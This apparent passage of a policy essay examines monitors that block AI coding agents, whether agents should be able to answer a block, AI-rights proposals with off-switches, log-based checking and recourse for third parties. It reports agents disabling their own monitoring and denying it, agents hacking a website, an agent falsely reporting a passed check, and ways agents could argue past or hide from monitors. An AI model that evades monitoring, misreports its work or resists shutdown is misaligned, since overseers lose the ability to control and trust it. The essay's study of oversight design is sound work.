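When Anthropic tested the monitor on 10,000 actions from its employees' sessions, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. Even at that low rate, an agent that took 100 harmless actions would have a 33% chance of at least one wrongful block if mistakes were independent. Anthropic says that a wrongful block typically leads to only one retry, because the agent gets the reason and keeps working. The monitor also let through 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 10% to 30%.

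Anthropic also reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll software company, included a block, and calls this evidence that the monitor is useful. This is weak evidence because the figure includes wrongful blocks.

Both companies rely on the user as the final reviewer, which may be a weakness. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. In an experiment, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, whereas auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Claude Code's users also reject 39% of the plans it proposes, so they do read some of what they are asked to approve. A rare warning with an explanation might get more attention than one of many routine prompts,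 but the experiment didn't test that.

| | OpenAI's misalignment monitoring | Claude Code's auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | Its task stops | The reason for the block, and a chance to try another way |
| The user or business | Findings and sometimes an option to continue, or an alert that may give no reason | The blocked command, the rule, and ways to retry or add an exception |
| Third parties | No notice that OpenAI describes | No notice that Anthropic describes |

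These are forms of notice and review, but Anthropic tells the agent why it was blocked so that long tasks can continue, not because it thinks the agent is entitled to know.

### The case for letting an agent answer

An agent may have information that the monitor lacks. Anthropic's monitor receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the results of those commands. Suppose a user says "cancel my job", and the agent looks up her jobs, finds one called abc123 and tries to cancel it. The monitor can't check whether the agent found that name or made it up. If the agent could reply, it could point to the result of its lookup.

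Letting the agent reply could also save the user's work. If a monitor stops an agent at 1 a.m. while the user is asleep, only the agent can answer before morning. Codex has a reviewer for risky actions, and when it rejects an action, it gives the agent the reasons. OpenAI found that in its internal use, the agent then reached an acceptable solution in more than half of cases.

In Huang and Grote's terms, though, this is recourse rather than contestation, because nobody considers whether the block was wrong. Recourse is more useful here than in a dispute over a ban, since the user mostly wants the task done and doesn't care whether the agent is proved right. But it doesn't correct the monitor's mistake, so the monitor will block the same harmless action again.

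Some philosophers and lawyers also think that future AI systems may have interests of their own. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) argue that the law could still require an off-switch if it recognised some AI systems as persons, because switching a system off is reversible if its *weights* (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and current state are saved. They compare this to quarantine, which restricts a person's liberty but doesn't kill them.

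Alexander and Simon propose that a trusted AI system that is not itself a person watch other AI systems and suspend any that showed published signs of danger. A board of humans and AI persons would review each case. The suspended system would have a right to an evidence-based hearing, a representative and an appeal, and the government might have to justify the suspension again at regular intervals. American courts decide how much procedure someone is owed using the Supreme Court's test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). They weigh the person's interest, the risk of a mistake and how far extra safeguards would reduce it, and the government's interest. Alexander and Simon would apply roughly the same test to AI persons.

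The suspended system couldn't speak for itself, so a representative it had chosen in advance would speak for it. This representative would be worse off than a British special advocate, who can talk to the suspect before reading the secret file. Alexander and Simon suggest that some systems could take part from inside a virtual environment, if it was secure enough. They concede that acting on predictions of danger may be the most controversial part of their plan. They mention COMPAS, whose scores Eric Loomis could not check, as one of the precedents.

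Alexander and Simon don't propose any of this for current systems, which they think don't meet the leading criteria for personhood. They argue that fair procedures could make future systems safer, because a system that expects to be switched back on has less reason to resist being switched off. This prediction is reasonable for a self-interested system, but nobody can test it on the kind of system they have in mind.

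### The case against

An agent's answer to an accusation may be persuasive but false. Anthropic removes the agent's own words from what the monitor reads, because the agent might write something like "this is safe because the user implicitly approved it earlier". In Anthropic's tests, adding the agent's messages and the results of its commands made the monitor worse at catching dangerous actions. This is the best available evidence against letting agents argue freely. But the test added the messages and results together, and Anthropic thinks the monitor did worse partly because a longer transcript is harder to read. The test also used the agent's running commentary, and a short answer to a specific accusation might do less harm.

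Agents sometimes give false accounts of what they have done. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents had weakened its safety monitoring and that one of them then denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

OpenAI nevertheless lets the Codex reviewer read more than Anthropic's monitor does. According to *Auto-review*, the reviewer usually gets the agent's visible messages and the results of its commands, but never its private reasoning. The reviewer could therefore confirm that the agent had looked up job abc123. It is also more exposed to misleading messages from the agent and to malicious instructions hidden in web pages the agent has read.

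Explaining a flag could also teach an agent to hide its misconduct, as researchers of strategic classification fear people will. As with people, the danger is smaller when the rule describes the harm itself. Anthropic lets users print its built-in rules, which mostly describe harmful acts such as deleting cloud storage. An agent that knew the rule could still try to hide the deletion in a script, so Anthropic instructs the monitor to judge what the script would do. OpenAI's misalignment monitor also reads the agent's reasoning. Secrecy is easier to defend there, because an agent that learned which phrase in its reasoning had set off a flag could drop the phrase without changing its plan.

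The lesson could also spread further among AI agents than among people. A suspended driver can tell his friends what triggered the flag. But if a company trained its next model on sessions in which agents had argued their way past the monitor, the training could reward whatever arguments had worked, true or not, and every copy of the new model would tend to use them.

Retries pose a smaller version of this risk, because the agent learns a little more from each one about what the monitor will accept. The limits of three and twenty blocks serve much the same purpose as Stewart's limit of 50 test queries. OpenAI also looks for attempts to game the Codex reviewer and stops the agent after repeated denials.

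A broader objection to AI rights is that they would make it harder to shut down a dangerous system. Alexander and Simon cite the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the historian Yuval Noah Harari among those who fear this. Holding the hearing after the shutdown avoids most of this problem, because a dangerous agent left running until its hearing would have time to do more damage.

### Checking the answer against the log

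A reviewer could let an agent reply only by pointing to entries in its log. The reviewer would disregard a claim such as "The user approved this" unless the agent identified the message, and would then read the message itself and ignore the agent's description of it. This would require a complete log that the agent could not alter.

Logs are long, so the right entry is hard to find. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, developed a program that groups the entries into units, each consisting of what the user asked for, what the agent did and what happened. It sorts the units by task and links each piece of evidence to its place in the original log. It uses fixed rules and no AI model, so it can't add events that aren't in the log. An AI monitor then reads the result, picks out the decision that the user most needs to check and cites the evidence.

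One test used 100 real programming sessions, cut off just before the user objected to something the agent had done, and the monitor had to identify the problem. All eight models tested cited the right evidence more often with the organised log than with the raw one, but even the best did so in only 61% of sessions. Three of the models, reading raw logs, cited the right evidence in an average of 67% of the shortest third of sessions but only 42% of the longest third. Organising the longest logs raised the 42% figure by 11 percentage points.

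A separate test measured false alarms. It mixed 50 sessions containing a decision that the agent should have disclosed with 50 that contained none.

| Monitor | Caught, raw log | Caught, organised log | False alarms, raw log | False alarms, organised log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 90% | 94% | 88% | 84% |
| Kimi K3 | 50% | 58% | 40% | 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | 46% | 54% | 36% | 16% |

Sun and colleagues also ran the same comparison on two sets of software projects. Across all three sets, the organised evidence improved detection in all nine comparisons and reduced false alarms in eight. These monitors are still poor judges, however. GPT-5.6 Luna flagged nearly every session, so it caught nearly all of those that contained a decision worth disclosing. GLM-5.3 did best on false alarms, but if only one session in 20 contained such a decision, about 85% of its alerts would be false.

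Better access to the record won't fix most of these errors. Sun and colleagues found that when the same three models failed, they usually had the relevant evidence but misjudged it. This was true of every failure in the 100 real sessions. Anthropic similarly found that when its monitor missed a dangerous action, it had usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action.

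These experiments didn't include an accused agent defending itself. The closest are five case studies in which Sun and colleagues gave Codex tools for checking its own work. In one, Codex had to speed up some software and confirm that the software could still reach an outside service. Without the tools, Codex reported that the check had passed. With them, it found that the program had reused an old response and never contacted the service, and it corrected its report. Each case was run only once with the tools and once without, so the five cases show only that such checks sometimes work. Codex was also checking itself, and self-checking is poorly suited to catching an agent that wants to mislead.

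Checking an agent's reply against the log could expose an invented approval, but the log doesn't always show what a user meant by a real one. Anthropic describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old versions of some code. The agent tried to delete versions on a shared server, though the user may have wanted to delete only her own copies. The agent could truthfully cite her message in its defence, but only she can say what she meant by it.

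### People who never hired the agent

The supplier whose documents disappeared can't open the shop owner's chat and read the findings. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) looked for ways people like him could object. Of the 63 public documents about AI agents it examined, including 46 research papers, 37 clearly described some record of what the agent did. Only two clearly described a way to repair the damage, and only one clearly described a way to challenge an action. That one was a general paper on designing AI that people can contest, and it didn't describe a working agent.

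The other systems may still have a complaints procedure. Another 28 documents partly described one, research papers have little reason to discuss customer service, and companies may not publish the procedures they have. One person also did the main coding. But a procedure that outsiders can't find is of little use to the supplier. Developers describe in detail the logs they need to fix their software, but seldom explain how anyone else could use them.

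Third parties may not even learn that an agent affected them. OpenAI didn't know for a week that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, so it couldn't have warned anyone during that time, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). In another case, OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki. CTech, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI officials knew about the takeover for weeks before it became public and didn't disclose it.

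A third party's complaint is often the opposite of a user's. A shop owner may object that the monitor stopped her agent for no reason, while a supplier objects that the monitor didn't stop the agent sooner. The EU's Digital Services Act already lets people complain both when a platform removes a social media post and when it leaves up a post they reported.

Shi and DiFranzo propose giving every important action an identifying number that an affected person could quote. For example, an agent might cancel a passenger's seat while changing her friend's booking. By quoting the number, the passenger would learn what the agent did to her booking, what authority it claimed, which company is responsible and how to get the mistake corrected. She wouldn't see the rest of the log, which might contain her friend's messages and card details. The company would have to keep the record long enough for her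 to discover the problem, perhaps at the airport.

### Which arguments carry over

The argument that access corrects errors also applies to agents, but it is a stronger reason to show the evidence to the user than to the agent. A burglary suspect may be the only person who remembers arguing with a cashier. An agent seldom has such private knowledge, because most of the relevant information it has about a task is in its log. The log often doesn't record what the user intended, so she is usually the best person to ask. The agent is most useful when the monitor has seen only part of the log, as with job abc123.

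A business whose product stops working because a monitor wrongly flagged an AI agent is also harmed, much as Hanson was, and if no reason is given, it similarly has to guess why. The three questions from *Mathews* make sense here without any theory of AI interests, if the interest considered is the user's. A brief pause in a harmless task needs little procedure, but a business that loses a week's work should get the findings and access to someone at the AI company who can reverse the stop.

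Other arguments depend on whether the agent itself can be wronged. Studies have found that people care about a fair hearing even when they lose, but those studies measured human reactions, and an agent's polite acceptance of a block is not evidence of whether it feels fairly treated. It is also unclear who would hold the right to see the evidence. Alexander and Simon point out that a single language model runs as a huge number of short-lived copies, none with the lasting identity needed to hold it responsible. A user might start a new copy to answer for one that ended yesterday, but the new copy would know about the disputed action only from reading the log, like any other reviewer.

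Even if agents did have interests, a pause might harm them less than it harms a person. A driver who wins his appeal after six months never gets those months back, whereas a suspended system, according to Alexander and Simon, experiences nothing and can resume where it left off. That is a reason to put less weight on a hearing before the stop and more on saving the agent's state afterwards. Saving the state would help the user whether or not agents have interests, because she could resume the task if the flag turned out to be false. Businesses using OpenAI's models generally can't do that now.
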